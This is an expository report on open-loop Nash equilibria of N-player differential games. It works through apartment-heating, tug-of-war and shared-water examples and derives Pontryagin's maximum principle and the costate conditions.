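# Open-loop Nash equilibria of N-player differential games with running and terminal costs

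## What is a differential game?

A differential game is a mathematical model of several decision-makers who steer one system in continuous time, each trying to minimize their own cost. Examples include countries that pollute the same lake and firms that compete for the same customers while their factories grow or wear out. The theory takes most of its methods from optimal control theory, the mathematics of steering a system over time at least cost. Its ideas about what should count as a solution when players' interests partly conflict come from game theory. One such solution is the open-loop Nash equilibrium, in which each player fixes a plan of action over time at the start, and no player can gain by changing only their own plan.

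### One controller

Suppose a tenant heats an apartment on a winter evening. The *state* of the system, $x(t)$, is what one must know at time $t$, besides the heater's future settings, to work out how the system will evolve. The indoor air temperature alone may be enough, but that is a modelling decision. If thick brick walls absorb heat and release it hours later, two apartments with the same air temperature can warm or cool differently, so the state should also include the temperature of the walls.

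The *control*, $u(t)$, is what the tenant chooses at each moment: the heat output. A differential equation ties the two together:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = f(t, x, u), \qquad x(0) = x_0.$$

For the apartment, $f$ might be $-a(x - w) + u$. Heat leaks out at a rate proportional to the gap between the indoor temperature $x$ and the outdoor temperature $w$, and the heater adds heat through the term $u$.

The tenant pays in two ways. A *running cost* $L(t, x, u)$ builds up through the evening. Starr (1969), in *Nonzero-Sum Differential Games*, a Harvard report that works through this very example, wrote it as $\tfrac12 q x^2 + c u + \tfrac12 p u^2$, where $x$ now counts degrees above or below the temperature the tenant likes best. The first term is discomfort, the second is fuel, and the third is wear on a furnace that runs too hard. Then there is a *terminal cost* $K(x(T))$, which depends only on the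 state at the end of the game. The length of the game, $T$, is its *horizon*. The total is

$$J = K(x(T)) + \int_0^T L(t, x(t), u(t))\,dt.$$

Without a terminal cost, the tenant would let the heater die down shortly before $T$, because warmth left in the room at $T$ is worth nothing to him. A term such as $\tfrac12 s\,x(T)^2$ penalizes him for ending the evening in a cold room. Economic models need the same kind of term to value the machinery that a firm still owns when its planning period ends, and Ciletti and Starr (1970), in *Differential Games*, remarked that this value is especially hard to determine.

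### Several players

Now let there be $N$ players. Player $i$ chooses a control $u_i(t)$ from a set $U_i$ of allowed values. All of them act on one state, which may be a vector with many components, and each has a separate cost:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = f(t, x, u_1, \dots, u_N), \qquad x(0) = x_0,$$

$$J_i = K_i(x(T)) + \int_0^T L_i(t, x(t), u_1(t), \dots, u_N(t))\,dt, \qquad i = 1, \dots, N.$$

This is the general $N$-player differential game with running and terminal costs. The horizon $T$ is fixed and the same for all players. Many economists write the game with players maximising payoffs instead of minimising costs, which is equivalent up to a change of sign.

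Players can affect one another by two routes. One player's control may enter another's cost directly, or it may move the state that the other cares about. The heating example has only the second kind of link. Starr supposed two apartments with a common wall and an outdoor temperature 40 °F below the 70 °F that both tenants prefer. In units where each apartment has a heat capacity of one, his figures give

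$$\frac{dx_1}{dt} = -4(x_1 + 40) - 10(x_1 - x_2) + u_1,$$

$$\frac{dx_2}{dt} = -4(x_2 + 40) - 10(x_2 - x_1) + u_2.$$

Each tenant's running cost, $\tfrac32 x_i^2 + u_i + \tfrac1{20} u_i^2$, depends only on that tenant's own state $x_i$ and control $u_i$. The problem is still a game because heat passes through the wall, so each tenant's control affects the neighbour's state and therefore the neighbour's cost.

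Ciletti and Starr sketched a model of competing firms in which the state lists the capital of every firm in an industry. A firm's capital determines its output, and the outputs of all the firms together determine the price of each firm's product. Each firm's management chooses how fast to pay out profits to shareholders, and the profits it keeps add to the firm's capital. The running payoff is the discounted payout, and the terminal payoff is the value of the capital left at the end. States in economic applications are usually stocks of this kind. *A Crash Course in Differential Games and Applications* (de Zeeuw, 2024) lists resources, capital, pollution and knowledge.

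Some special cases have their own theories. With $N = 1$, the game is an ordinary optimal control problem. If all players have the same cost and the same information, they amount to a single controller who chooses every player's control. A two-player game with $J_1 + J_2 = 0$, where one player's loss is the other's gain, is called *zero-sum*.

### From pursuit to economic competition

The zero-sum case came first. Rufus Isaacs joined the RAND Corporation in 1948, when it worked mainly on military problems for the US Air Force. According to MacTutor's *Rufus Philip Isaacs*, discussions there of how a missile should chase an aircraft made no progress until Isaacs saw that the best pursuit and the best evasion must be found together. His first paper on the subject, *Games of Pursuit* (1951), included a driver trying to run down a pedestrian in a large empty parking lot. *Differential Games II*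 (Isaacs, 1954) took up the formal definition. Colleagues told him that the work was too hard, was not rigorous and had no existence theorem. According to *Rufus Philip Isaacs and the Early Years of Differential Games*, the theory circulated only in internal RAND papers until his book appeared in 1965.

James Case extended some of these results to $N$ players with separate costs in a 1967 University of Michigan report, *Equilibrium Points of N-Person Differential Games*. Starr and Ho (1969), in the journal article *Nonzero-Sum Differential Games*, credited Case with this but noted that he had not explored the consequences of dropping the zero-sum assumption or discussed practical uses. They wanted to study economic competition, where rivals nearly always have some interests in common. Two firms in a price war, for example, would both like it to end. Starr's report of the same title closes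 with unsolved models of advertising, dividend policy, wage bargaining and international trade. Case (1971), in *A Differential Game in Economics*, soon analyzed two firms that make the same commodity. Economists in general were slower to take an interest. De Zeeuw recalls that they long preferred repeated games, in which the players face the same situation each time, but turned to differential games because so many economic problems involve a situation that changes as people act on it.

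### Equilibrium, first without time

Each side's aim is fairly clear in a zero-sum game, but not when each player has a separate cost, because in general no set of choices minimises every player's cost at once. Starr and Ho considered three kinds of solution, including the Nash equilibrium, which is the one this report covers.

It is easiest to see in a *static* game, where each player makes a single choice without knowing what the others will choose. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one per player, such that no player can lower his own cost by changing his own choice while the others keep theirs. The standard illustration is the prisoners' dilemma. Two prisoners sit in separate cells, and each holds evidence of a serious crime by the other. Conviction for the serious crime carries ten years; without the evidence the state can prove only a lesser offence, worth two. The prosecutor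 offers to halve the sentence of anyone who talks. The costs, in years for prisoner 1 and then prisoner 2, are:

| | Prisoner 2 stays silent | Prisoner 2 talks |
|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner 1 stays silent** | 2, 2 | 10, 1 |
| **Prisoner 1 talks** | 1, 10 | 5, 5 |

Prisoner 1 does better to talk whether prisoner 2 stays silent (one year instead of two) or talks (five years instead of ten). The same is true for prisoner 2, so the only equilibrium is for both to talk and serve five years, although both would serve two if they stayed silent. In an equilibrium, no player can do better by changing only their own choice. The outcome need not be good for the group, and Starr warned against calling it "optimal".

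The two apartments have the same problem. Suppose that both tenants hold their heat output steady until the temperatures settle, so that each chooses a single number. One more unit of heat from tenant 1 then warms his own apartment by 14/96 of a degree and his neighbour's by 10/96. He pays for the whole unit but considers only the effect on his own apartment. When each tenant chooses the best output given the other's, both supply about 79 units, live at roughly 50 °F and bear a cost of about 1,007 a day. If they chose together, each would supply about 101 units, the rooms would be at 55 °F, and the cost would fall to about 937, which is the 7% saving that Starr reported. But each tenant has an incentive to break this agreement. If he expects his neighbour to supply 101 units, his own best output is 73, which lowers his cost to 872 and raises the neighbour's to 1,081. If both cut their output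 to 73, each bears a cost of about 1,052, which is more than the 1,007 they would bear without an agreement.

A game may have several equilibria, or none. Starr and Ho described a couple who would rather spend the evening together than apart, though he prefers football and she prefers a concert. Going to the football together is an equilibrium, as is going to the concert together, and the definition does not single out either one. Bressan's *Noncooperative Differential Games* describes a game in which two players each show a coin, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. The loser would have done better to show the other side, so no pair of definite choices is an equilibrium.

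A differential game fits the same definition if we treat a player's whole course of action over $[0, T]$ as a single choice. The courses of action available to a player then depend on what the player can observe.

### What the players know

The *information structure* of a game specifies what each player knows at the start and what each can observe later. Bressan makes the usual assumptions that every player knows the function $f$, the controls available to everyone, all the players' costs, and the initial state $x_0$, and has a clock.

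Models differ in what the players observe after the start. In an *open-loop* game they observe nothing, so each control can depend only on time and on the initial state $x_0$, which everyone already knows. A control path $u_i(\cdot)$ that is chosen at the start and never revised is called a *plan*. In a *feedback* game each player sees the current state and can adopt a rule $u_i = \varphi_i(t, x)$ that gives a control for every state that might arise. In other games, players get noisy, late or occasional readings of the state, or see only some of its components, or a leader announces a strategy before the others choose. Some of these games are very hard to analyse. Ciletti and Starr pointed out that when players hold different information, each must estimate what the others know, then what the others think he knows, and so on without end.

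The difference between a plan and a rule is like the difference between a timer and a thermostat. Suppose tenant 1 switches his heater off and goes away for the weekend. If tenant 2's heater is on a timer, it follows its schedule and her rooms get colder. If it is on a thermostat, it works harder as the temperature drops, and some of the extra heat leaks through the wall into the empty apartment.

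If a tenant had no neighbours and nothing unexpected could happen, the choice between a timer and a thermostat would not matter, because he could work out in advance what the thermostat would do and set the timer to match. The choice matters when he has neighbours. A tenant who knows that his neighbour uses a thermostat has a reason to use less heating himself, because the neighbour's heater will make up part of the shortfall. He would have no such reason if the neighbour used a timer. The equilibrium can therefore change with what the players can observe.

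Open-loop players still know the dynamics, the initial state and one another's costs. A player who correctly anticipates the others' plans can calculate the state at every later time without observing it, but cannot respond if the state turns out to be different.

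## What does an open-loop Nash equilibrium require?

Player $i$ makes a single choice, a whole plan from the set $\mathcal U_i$ of admissible plans. In Bressan's definition, this set contains all measurable functions $u_i(\cdot)$ from $[0,T]$ into $U_i$, the set of allowed control values. Measurability is a mild technical condition that excludes functions so irregular that the integrals in the game would be undefined. It still allows plans that jump, such as a heater schedule that switches between off and full power. Two plans that differ only at isolated moments lead to the same states and costs, so they count as one plan.

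Once every player has chosen a plan, the controls in $f$ are known functions of time. For the costs to be well defined, the resulting differential equation must also have exactly one solution on the whole of $[0,T]$. The equation $dx/dt = x^2$ with $x(0)=1$ has the solution $1/(1-t)$, which becomes infinite at $t=1$, so a game with horizon 2 would have no final state. The equation $dx/dt = 2\sqrt{|x|}$ with $x(0)=0$ has both $x=0$ and $x=t^2$ as solutions, so the same plans could give two different costs. Bressan rules out both cases by assuming that $f$ is continuous, that it has continuous derivatives in $x$, that the control values lie in a closed and bounded set, and that $|f| \le C(1+|x|)$ for some constant $C$.

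Under these conditions every combination of plans produces one trajectory and $N$ numbers, $J_1, \dots, J_N$. Write $u_{-i}$ for the plans of everyone except player $i$. An open-loop Nash equilibrium is a set of admissible plans $u_1^*, \dots, u_N^*$ such that, for each player $i$,

$$J_i(u_i^*, u_{-i}^*) \le J_i(u_i, u_{-i}^*) \quad \text{for every } u_i \in \mathcal U_i.$$

Each player has one such inequality, which must hold against every admissible plan, however different from $u_i^*$. A player may have another plan that is equally good, but not one that is better. The inequalities cover changes by one player at a time. Starr noted that with three or more players, a group might still gain by changing plans together.

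### A tug-of-war

Two players pull on a state that starts at $x(0)=0$ and moves according to $dx/dt = u_1 + u_2$ for one unit of time. Player 1 wants it to finish near 1 and player 2 wants it to finish near −1. Both dislike effort:

$$J_1 = \tfrac12 (x(1)-1)^2 + \tfrac12\int_0^1 u_1^2\,dt, \qquad J_2 = \tfrac12 (x(1)+1)^2 + \tfrac12\int_0^1 u_2^2\,dt.$$

The controls can be any real numbers, so they are not confined to a bounded set as they are in Bressan. It is enough to admit only plans with a finite effort cost.

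The equilibrium is $u_1 = 1$ and $u_2 = -1$ throughout. To check this for player 1, suppose that player 2 pulls at −1, and let $a = \int_0^1 u_1\,dt$ be player 1's total pull. The state then ends at $a-1$. Since $\int u_1^2\,dt = a^2 + \int (u_1-a)^2\,dt$, player 1's cost is

$$J_1 = 1 + (a-1)^2 + \tfrac12\int_0^1 (u_1 - a)^2\,dt.$$

The second term is the penalty for pulling too much or too little in total, and the third is the added cost of pulling unevenly. Both are zero only when $u_1 = 1$ at all times, so every other plan gives player 1 a higher cost. The same calculation with the signs reversed works for player 2.

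In this equilibrium the state never moves. Each player pays ½ for missing the target and ½ for effort, a total of 1. If neither had pulled, the state would have finished in the same place and each would have paid only ½. But a player who stops alone lets the state go all the way to the other's target and pays 2. The costs to player 1 and then player 2 are:

| | Player 2 pulls at −1 | Player 2 rests |
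|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 pulls at 1** | 1, 1 | ½, 2 |
| **Player 1 rests** | 2, ½ | ½, ½ |

If these were the only plans available, resting together would also be an equilibrium, because a player whose rival rests has a cost of ½ whether it pulls or rests. It is not an equilibrium of the actual game, where players can also pull at any intermediate strength. If player 2 rests, player 1's best plan is to pull at ½. The state then ends at ½, player 1's cost falls to ¼, and player 2's cost rises to 1.125. Whether a set of plans is an equilibrium can therefore depend on which alternatives the modeller allows.

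### Plans that are best responses to one another

Another way to write the definition uses the set $B_i(u_{-i})$ of player $i$'s best responses, meaning all the plans that minimise $J_i$ when the others follow $u_{-i}$. This set may contain one plan, many plans or none. The best-response map takes a combination of plans $u$ to the combinations in which every player responds optimally to $u$:

$$B(u) = B_1(u_{-1}) \times \dots \times B_N(u_{-N}).$$

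An equilibrium is a *fixed point* of this map, a combination $u^*$ with $u^* \in B(u^*)$. In the tug-of-war, if player 2's total pull is $b$, player 1's best response is a steady pull of $(1-b)/2$. If player 1's total is $a$, player 2's best response is a steady pull of $-(1+a)/2$. So a player who expects the rival to pull with strength $c$ pulls back with strength $(1+c)/2$. For example, the best response to no pull is ½, and to ½ it is ¾. Each player's response matches what the rival expected only when both pull with strength 1.

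Finding a fixed point means solving $N$ optimal control problems at once. When the other players' plans are given, they enter $f$ and $L_i$ as known functions of time, and player $i$ faces an ordinary problem with a single controller. But those plans are themselves solutions of such problems. In Bressan's two-player version, each problem's solution is a parameter in the other, so neither can be solved first. Starr proposed solving each player's problem in terms of the rivals' unknown controls, then looking for controls that make all the solutions consistent. The Hamiltonian conditions of optimal control theory give the equations for this.

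It is also possible to combine the $N$ inequalities into one. Bongarti and Hintermüller (2025), in *Structure versus regularity of set-valued maps in convex generalized Nash equilibrium problems*, use a function named after Nikaido and Isoda:

$$\Psi(u, v) = \sum_{i=1}^N J_i(v_i, u_{-i}).$$

Each term is one player's cost when only that player switches from $u_i$ to $v_i$. The plans $u^*$ are an equilibrium exactly when $\Psi(u^*,u^*) \le \Psi(u^*,v)$ for every admissible $v$. If some player could lower their cost by switching alone, a $v$ that changes only that player's plan would lower the sum. Conversely, if no player can do this, no $v$ lowers any term, so the sum can't fall. When both players rest in the tug-of-war, each could lower their cost by ¼ by switching alone, so the lowest value of $\Psi(u,v)$ over $v$ is ½ below $\Psi(u,u)$, while at the equilibrium the two are equal.

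### What stays fixed when one player deviates

The inequalities compare player $i$'s plans with the other players' control paths held fixed, but the state path changes with player $i$'s plan. If player 1 rests while player 2 follows the equilibrium plan, the state moves from 0 to −1, and player 2 keeps pulling at −1 to the end, without easing off as the target gets closer or stopping on reaching it.

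Suppose instead that player 2 could see the state and followed the rule $u_2 = -1 - x$, which reduces the pull as the state moves toward −1. As long as player 1 pulls at 1, the state stays at 0 and the rule gives $u_2 = -1$, as the plan did. But if player 1 rests, the state now reaches only about −0.63, and player 1's cost is about 1.33 instead of 2. Under this rule, $u_1 = 1$ is no longer player 1's best response. Whether a course of play is an equilibrium therefore depends on what the other players would do if somebody deviated, as well as on the controls and states that occur.

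The same distinction appears in the theory of mean-field games, which approximates games with very many players. *An Introduction to Mean Field Games using probabilistic methods* (2019) and *Non-asymptotic convergence rates for mean-field games* (2021), for example, both include it.

*Optimal policies for environmental assets under spatial heterogeneity and global awareness* (2025) describes open-loop behaviour as more "myopic" because the players do not react to the state. The word is a little misleading, because open-loop players look ahead to the end of the game but ignore any influence they might have on one another's controls. Whether player 2 would keep pulling at −1 after the state had moved is a question about commitment, which becomes important once the players can observe the state.

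### Approximate equilibria

Exact equilibria can be hard to find, and a small possible gain may not be worth the trouble of changing a plan. For a number $\varepsilon \ge 0$, a set of plans is an *ε-equilibrium* if no player can save more than $\varepsilon$ by deviating alone:

$$J_i(u_i^*, u_{-i}^*) \le J_i(u_i, u_{-i}^*) + \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } i \text{ and every } u_i \in \mathcal U_i.$$

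With $\varepsilon = 0$ this is the original definition.

Hao and Shi (2026), in *An α-Potential Game Approach to N-Player Stochastic Linear-Quadratic Differential Games*, use the idea for games with random disturbances. They construct one function of all the players' plans. When one player deviates, the change in this function differs from the change in that player's cost by at most $\alpha$. Any plans that bring the function within $\varepsilon$ of its lowest possible value are an $(\alpha+\varepsilon)$-equilibrium, because a deviation can lower the function by at most $\varepsilon$ and so can lower the deviating player's cost by at most $\alpha+\varepsilon$.

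A small $\varepsilon$ means that no player can lower their cost much by deviating alone, but the plans may still be far from an exact equilibrium. Suppose both players in the tug-of-war pull with strength 0.8 instead of 1. Each player's cost is then 0.82. The best response to 0.8 is 0.9, which lowers a player's cost to 0.81, so these plans are an ε-equilibrium with $\varepsilon = 0.01$. The pulls are a fifth weaker than in the exact equilibrium, and the costs are 18% lower. If both players rest, their plans also form an ε-equilibrium, but only with $\varepsilon = 0.25$, which is half of each player's cost.

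### One equilibrium for one starting point

The initial state $x_0$ appears in every cost, so the inequalities refer to one starting point. If the tug-of-war starts from a general $x_0$, the two best-response equations become

$$a = \frac{1 - x_0 - b}{2}, \qquad b = -\frac{1 + x_0 + a}{2},$$

and their solution is $u_1 = 1 - x_0/3$ and $u_2 = -1 - x_0/3$, with the state ending at $x_0/3$. From $x_0 = 0.6$, for example, player 1 pulls at 0.8 and player 2 at −1.2. Player 1 begins closer to the target and has less to do. If the players kept the plans 1 and −1 that were right for $x_0 = 0$, each could save 0.09 by switching alone.

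Players can work out in advance which plan to use from each possible $x_0$, but a feedback equilibrium requires more. Bressan defines it as a set of rules that are best responses from every possible starting state and time.

### When the limits depend on the state

So far we have assumed that each player's set of admissible plans doesn't depend on what the others do. In *Infinite-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Difference Games with Coupled Affine Inequality Constraints*, Mohapatra (2026) calls such sets "rectangular" and regards the assumption as a key limitation of classical dynamic games. Many real constraints involve the state, which depends on all the players' actions.

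Two farms pump water for one unit of time from a tank that initially holds one unit. The water level follows $dx/dt = -u_1 - u_2$ with $x(0) = 1$, and neither farm can pump from an empty tank. Whether farm 1 can follow the plan $u_1 = 0.6$ depends on farm 2's plan. It can if farm 2 pumps at 0.3. If farm 2 also pumps at 0.6, the tank is empty at $t = 5/6$, and from then on the plans cannot be carried out, so they no longer determine a trajectory or a cost. A single farm could calculate the water level from its own plan, but with two farms, neither can check its plan without knowing the other's. Farms that could see the water level would stop pumping when it reached zero.

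A direct limit on the state causes the same problem. Mohapatra studies discrete-time games and uses the dynamics to eliminate the state from the constraints, as does *Generalized open-loop Nash equilibria in linear-quadratic difference games with coupled-affine inequality constraints* (2023). This leaves a condition at each step on the initial state and on the controls that all the players have used up to then. For some initial states, no combination of plans may satisfy these conditions.

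When the other players' plans $u_{-i}$ limit which plans are feasible for player $i$, the usual approach is to define a *generalized* Nash equilibrium, in which each player's plan is the best in the feasible set $\mathcal U_i(u_{-i})$, given the others' plans. Bongarti and Hintermüller (2026), in *State constrained convex Nash equilibrium problems coupled with linear hyperbolic PDEs*, apply this definition to a small gas network in which an operator and two competing suppliers act on the same flow.

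Under the new definition, we can tell which combinations are equilibria, but not how independent players would arrive at one. A static example from *Generalized Nash Equilibrium Problems* (Facchinei and Kanzow, 2007) can be applied to the two farms. Let $a_1$ and $a_2$ be the total amounts they pump. Farm 1 wants one unit and has cost $(a_1 - 1)^2$, farm 2 wants half a unit and has cost $(a_2 - \tfrac12)^2$, and the tank holds one unit, so $a_1 + a_2 \le 1$. Every division in which farm 1 takes between half a unit and the whole tank, and farm 2 takes the rest, is a generalized equilibrium, because neither farm wants less and the tank has no water left over. But if farm 1 expects to get everything while farm 2 expects an equal split, they will try to pump 1.5 units in total.

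The economist Tatsuro Ichiishi objected in 1983 that such a model is only a "pseudo-game", because each player must know the others' strategies to know what is feasible. Facchinei and Kanzow find this view too narrow, arguing that the model can describe situations in which some mechanism makes the players satisfy the constraints, and can also help to design rules. In one of their examples, each telephone wire in a shared cable is modelled as a player that must reach a minimum transmission rate at the lowest power. A single operator calculates an equilibrium and sets all the power levels accordingly.

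That is a good defence of the mathematics, but open-loop players choose separately and observe nothing, so they would need an agreement, a regulator or some other source of coordination from outside the game. A modeller who wants to keep the ordinary definition can replace the hard limit with a cost, such as a steep charge for drawing the water too low, provided that the dynamics still make sense beyond the limit. Some state limits require no coordination. Bressan describes oil producers who each own a reserve that shrinks only through their own extraction, so each can check a plan against the reserve without knowing what the others will do.

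## How does a player find a best response to the others' plans?

With the other players' plans fixed, player $i$ faces an optimal control problem. The usual tool is Pontryagin's maximum principle, which Lev Pontryagin and his colleagues developed in the 1950s. It gives conditions that the player's control must satisfy at each moment, so the player doesn't have to compare whole plans. According to *Discrete-Time Dynamic Noncooperative Game Theory* (2014), the first results of this kind on open-loop equilibria in continuous time appeared in 1969, in work by Starr and Ho and by Case.

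### A small change to one plan

The derivation begins by adding zero to the cost. Along any trajectory $f - dx/dt = 0$, so player $i$'s cost stays the same if we multiply this difference by any function $\lambda_i(t)$ and add it to the running cost. Stanford's *Lecture 4* (2026) uses this step for a single controller. Here $\lambda_i$ is a vector with one component for each component of the state. Define player $i$'s *Hamiltonian* as

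$$H_i = L_i + \lambda_i \cdot f.$$

The cost is then $K_i(x(T)) + \int_0^T (H_i - \lambda_i\cdot dx/dt)\,dt$, and integration by parts turns it into

$$J_i = K_i(x(T)) - \lambda_i(T)\cdot x(T) + \lambda_i(0)\cdot x_0 + \int_0^T \Big(H_i + \frac{d\lambda_i}{dt}\cdot x\Big)dt.$$

Now suppose that player $i$ changes the plan slightly, from $u_i$ to $u_i + \delta u_i$, while the others keep theirs. The state path shifts by some $\delta x$, with $\delta x(0) = 0$ because the game still starts at $x_0$. To first order, the cost changes by

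$$\delta J_i = \big(\nabla K_i(x(T)) - \lambda_i(T)\big)\cdot\delta x(T) + \int_0^T \Big[\Big(\frac{\partial H_i}{\partial x} + \frac{d\lambda_i}{dt}\Big)\cdot\delta x + \frac{\partial H_i}{\partial u_i}\cdot\delta u_i\Big]dt.$$

The awkward quantity is $\delta x$, which at each moment depends on all the earlier changes in the control. But $\lambda_i$ is still free, so we can choose it to make both coefficients of $\delta x$ vanish:

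$$\frac{d\lambda_i}{dt} = -\frac{\partial H_i}{\partial x}, \qquad \lambda_i(T) = \nabla K_i(x(T)).$$

This particular $\lambda_i$ is player $i$'s *costate*. All that remains of the change in cost is

$$\delta J_i = \int_0^T \frac{\partial H_i}{\partial u_i}\cdot\delta u_i\,dt.$$

If $\partial H_i/\partial u_i$ were nonzero over some stretch of time, player $i$ could lower the cost by moving the control in the direction opposite to the derivative's sign during that stretch. At a best response, the derivative must therefore be zero wherever the control can move both ways.

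The calculation depends on the others' controls staying fixed when $x$ shifts. In *A Very Short Tour on Differential Games*, Calogero (2020) does the same calculation for players who observe the state. In that case, the others' reactions to $\delta x$ add a term to the costate equation.

Considering small changes to the control is not enough when the control is at a limit. Lecture notes from LTH, Lund University's engineering faculty, give the example of a control with $|u| \le 1$. A player at $u = 1$ cannot go higher, so the derivative need not be zero there. A heater that is either off or on allows no small changes.

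A *needle variation* gets around both problems. Player $i$ keeps the plan except during a very short interval of length $\varepsilon$ just before some time $\tau$, and in that interval uses another allowed value $v$, which may be far from $u_i(\tau)$. The running cost changes by about $\varepsilon\,[L_i(v) - L_i(u_i)]$, and the state comes out of the interval displaced by about $\varepsilon\,[f(v) - f(u_i)]$. To find what the displacement costs later on, we can repeat the calculation above from time $\tau$ with the old plan. The only term left is $\lambda_i(\tau)\cdot\delta x(\tau)$. Adding the two effects gives a change in cost of about

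$$\varepsilon\,\big[H_i(v) - H_i(u_i)\big],$$

where everything else in $H_i$ has its value at time $\tau$. If $u_i$ is a best response, this cannot be negative for any $v$ in $U_i$. So the control minimises the Hamiltonian over all allowed values, including distant ones. For a full proof in a general setting, Dmitruk and Osmolovskii (2014), in *On the proof of Pontryagin's maximum principle by means of needle variations*, use packets of several needles. With the widths of the needles as the unknowns, each packet gives an ordinary minimisation problem in finitely many variables, and they combine the resulting conditions into one.

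Player $i$'s best response to $u_{-i}$ must therefore satisfy

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = f(t,x,u_1,\dots,u_N), \qquad x(0) = x_0,$$

$$\frac{d\lambda_i}{dt} = -\frac{\partial H_i}{\partial x}, \qquad \lambda_i(T) = \nabla K_i(x(T)),$$

$$H_i(t,x,u_i,u_{-i},\lambda_i) = \min_{v\in U_i} H_i(t,x,v,u_{-i},\lambda_i) \quad\text{at almost every } t.$$

"Almost every" allows exceptions at isolated moments, which do not affect the cost. In sources where players maximise payoffs, the costate has the opposite sign and the Hamiltonian is maximised, which is why the result is called the maximum principle.

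### The costate is a price

The needle argument also shows that the costate $\lambda_i(t)$ is the change in player $i$'s remaining cost per small change in the state at time $t$, with the others' plans fixed. Dockner, Feichtinger and Jorgensen (1985), in *Tractable Classes of Nonzero-Sum Open-Loop Nash Differential Games*, call it the shadow price of the state as player $i$ assesses it. Starr reached the same interpretation by instead assuming that player $i$ readjusts optimally after the disturbance while the others keep to their equilibrium controls. Readjusting does not change the result, because small changes to a plan that already minimizes cost have no first-order effect on that cost.

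Players can have different costates for the same state. In the tug-of-war, player 1's costate is $x(1) - 1 = -1$ and player 2's is $x(1) + 1 = 1$ throughout, so a small upward push to the state lowers player 1's cost by as much as it raises player 2's.

The tenant with one apartment shows how the two kinds of cost enter the price. The temperature follows $dx/dt = -a(x-w) + u$, the running cost is $\tfrac12 qx^2 + cu + \tfrac12 pu^2$, and the terminal cost is $\tfrac12 s\,x(T)^2$. The costate therefore satisfies

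$$\frac{d\lambda}{dt} = -qx + a\lambda, \qquad \lambda(T) = s\,x(T),$$

and its solution is

$$\lambda(t) = e^{-a(T-t)}\,s\,x(T) + \int_t^T e^{-a(r-t)}\,q\,x(r)\,dr.$$

The terminal cost appears only in the first term, as the value of an extra degree at the end of the evening. The second term adds up the later discomfort that an extra degree at time $t$ would prevent, so it is zero at $T$ and accumulates as we work backward. The exponentials account for heat loss, since only $e^{-a(r-t)}$ of an extra degree at time $t$ remains at time $r$.

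In a cold room $x$ is negative, and so is $\lambda$, because extra warmth would lower the tenant's cost. Minimising $cu + \tfrac12 pu^2 + \lambda u$ gives $u = (-\lambda - c)/p$ if $-\lambda > c$ and $u = 0$ otherwise, so the tenant heats only when a unit of warmth is worth more than the fuel for it.

With two apartments, each tenant has a price for both temperatures. In Starr's example, tenant 1's prices $\lambda_{11}$ for his own temperature and $\lambda_{12}$ for his neighbour's satisfy

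$$\frac{d\lambda_{11}}{dt} = -3x_1 + 14\lambda_{11} - 10\lambda_{12}, \qquad \frac{d\lambda_{12}}{dt} = -10\lambda_{11} + 14\lambda_{12}.$$

The first tenant's problem includes a costate for his neighbour's temperature because he loses less heat through the wall when his neighbour is warmer. In a long game, the temperatures and costates are nearly constant in the middle. Setting their derivatives to zero gives $\lambda_{11} \approx -8.9$ for his own temperature and $\lambda_{12} \approx -6.3$ for his neighbour's, so an extra degree next door is worth about 70% as much to him as one in his own rooms. His control is $u_1 = -10(1 + \lambda_{11})$, or about 79 units, the same output as when each tenant chose a single steady setting.

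### All the players at once

In an equilibrium, every player's conditions hold at the same time. The players share one state equation of dimension $n$, and each has its own costate equation of the same dimension. Together these give $n + nN$ differential equations, with $n$ conditions at the start and $nN$ at the end. For the two apartments, the conditions set two initial temperatures and four final costate values.

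This is a *two-point boundary value problem*. It is harder than a problem with all its conditions at the start, which we could solve by stepping forward in time. To move the state forward we need the controls, which depend on the costates. But we know the costates only at $T$, and there only as functions of the final state, which we have not yet found. Dockner and colleagues remarked that in most applications this problem has no explicit solution, and the usual approach is numerical. When the dynamics are linear and the costs quadratic, we can look for each costate as a matrix times the state, which leads to Riccati equations.

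Another difficulty, which Starr pointed out, is that each player's Hamiltonian is at a minimum with respect to that player's own control but generally not with respect to the other players' controls. In the tug-of-war, $\partial H_1/\partial u_2 = \lambda_1 = -1$, so player 1 would gain if player 2 pulled a little less hard. A single controller choosing both pulls to minimise one cost would already have made any such improvement. In a game these possible gains remain, so one cannot find the equilibrium by minimising one player's Hamiltonian over all the controls.

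A simple case can be solved by hand. Let $N$ players act on one shared number, which each would like to bring close to zero by time $T$ without much effort:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = u_1 + \dots + u_N, \qquad J_i = \tfrac12 x(T)^2 + \tfrac12\int_0^T u_i^2\,dt.$$

The Hamiltonian is $H_i = \tfrac12 u_i^2 + \lambda_i(u_1 + \dots + u_N)$. The state does not appear in it, so $d\lambda_i/dt = 0$ and each costate is constant. Its final value is $x(T)$, which means that every player has the same price, $\lambda_i = x(T)$, throughout the game. Minimising $H_i$ over $u_i$ gives

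$$u_i = -\lambda_i = -x(T).$$

Each player thus works at a steady rate equal to the distance that will remain at the end. Putting these controls into the state equation gives $x(T) = x_0 - NT\,x(T)$, and therefore

$$x(T) = \frac{x_0}{1+NT}, \qquad u_i = -\frac{x_0}{1+NT}, \qquad J_i = \frac{(1+T)\,x_0^2}{2(1+NT)^2}.$$

With two players and $T = x_0 = 1$, each player uses the constant control $-\tfrac13$ and the state ends at $\tfrac13$. Each player's cost is $\tfrac1{18}$ for the remaining distance plus $\tfrac1{18}$ for effort, a total of $\tfrac19$. To check this for player 1, let $a$ be the integral of player 1's control. If player 2 keeps to $-\tfrac13$, the state ends at $\tfrac23 + a$. Among controls with integral $a$, the constant control $a$ has the lowest effort cost, $\tfrac12a^2$. Player 1 therefore minimises $\tfrac12(\tfrac23+a)^2 + \tfrac12a^2$, which gives $a = -\tfrac13$.

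Each player considers only their own benefit from a smaller final state. If the two minimised the sum of their costs instead, each would use $-\tfrac25$, the state would end at $\tfrac15$, and each player's cost would be $\tfrac1{10}$. The relative difference grows with the number of players. With ten players, each player's cost would be $\tfrac1{121}$ in equilibrium, about two-thirds higher than the $\tfrac1{202}$ they would each have if they acted together.

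### The game inside the Hamiltonians

In the shared-state example, each player's control depended only on that player's costate. In general, the control that minimises $H_i$ at a given moment may also depend on the other players' controls at that moment. For given $t$, $x$ and $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_N$, the minimum conditions therefore describe a static game in which each player $i$ chooses $u_i$ from $U_i$ to minimise $H_i$. This game is a step in calculating the plans, and the players don't have to play it in real time. We need its equilibrium to write the controls as functions of the state and the costates, and so eliminate the controls from the differential equations.

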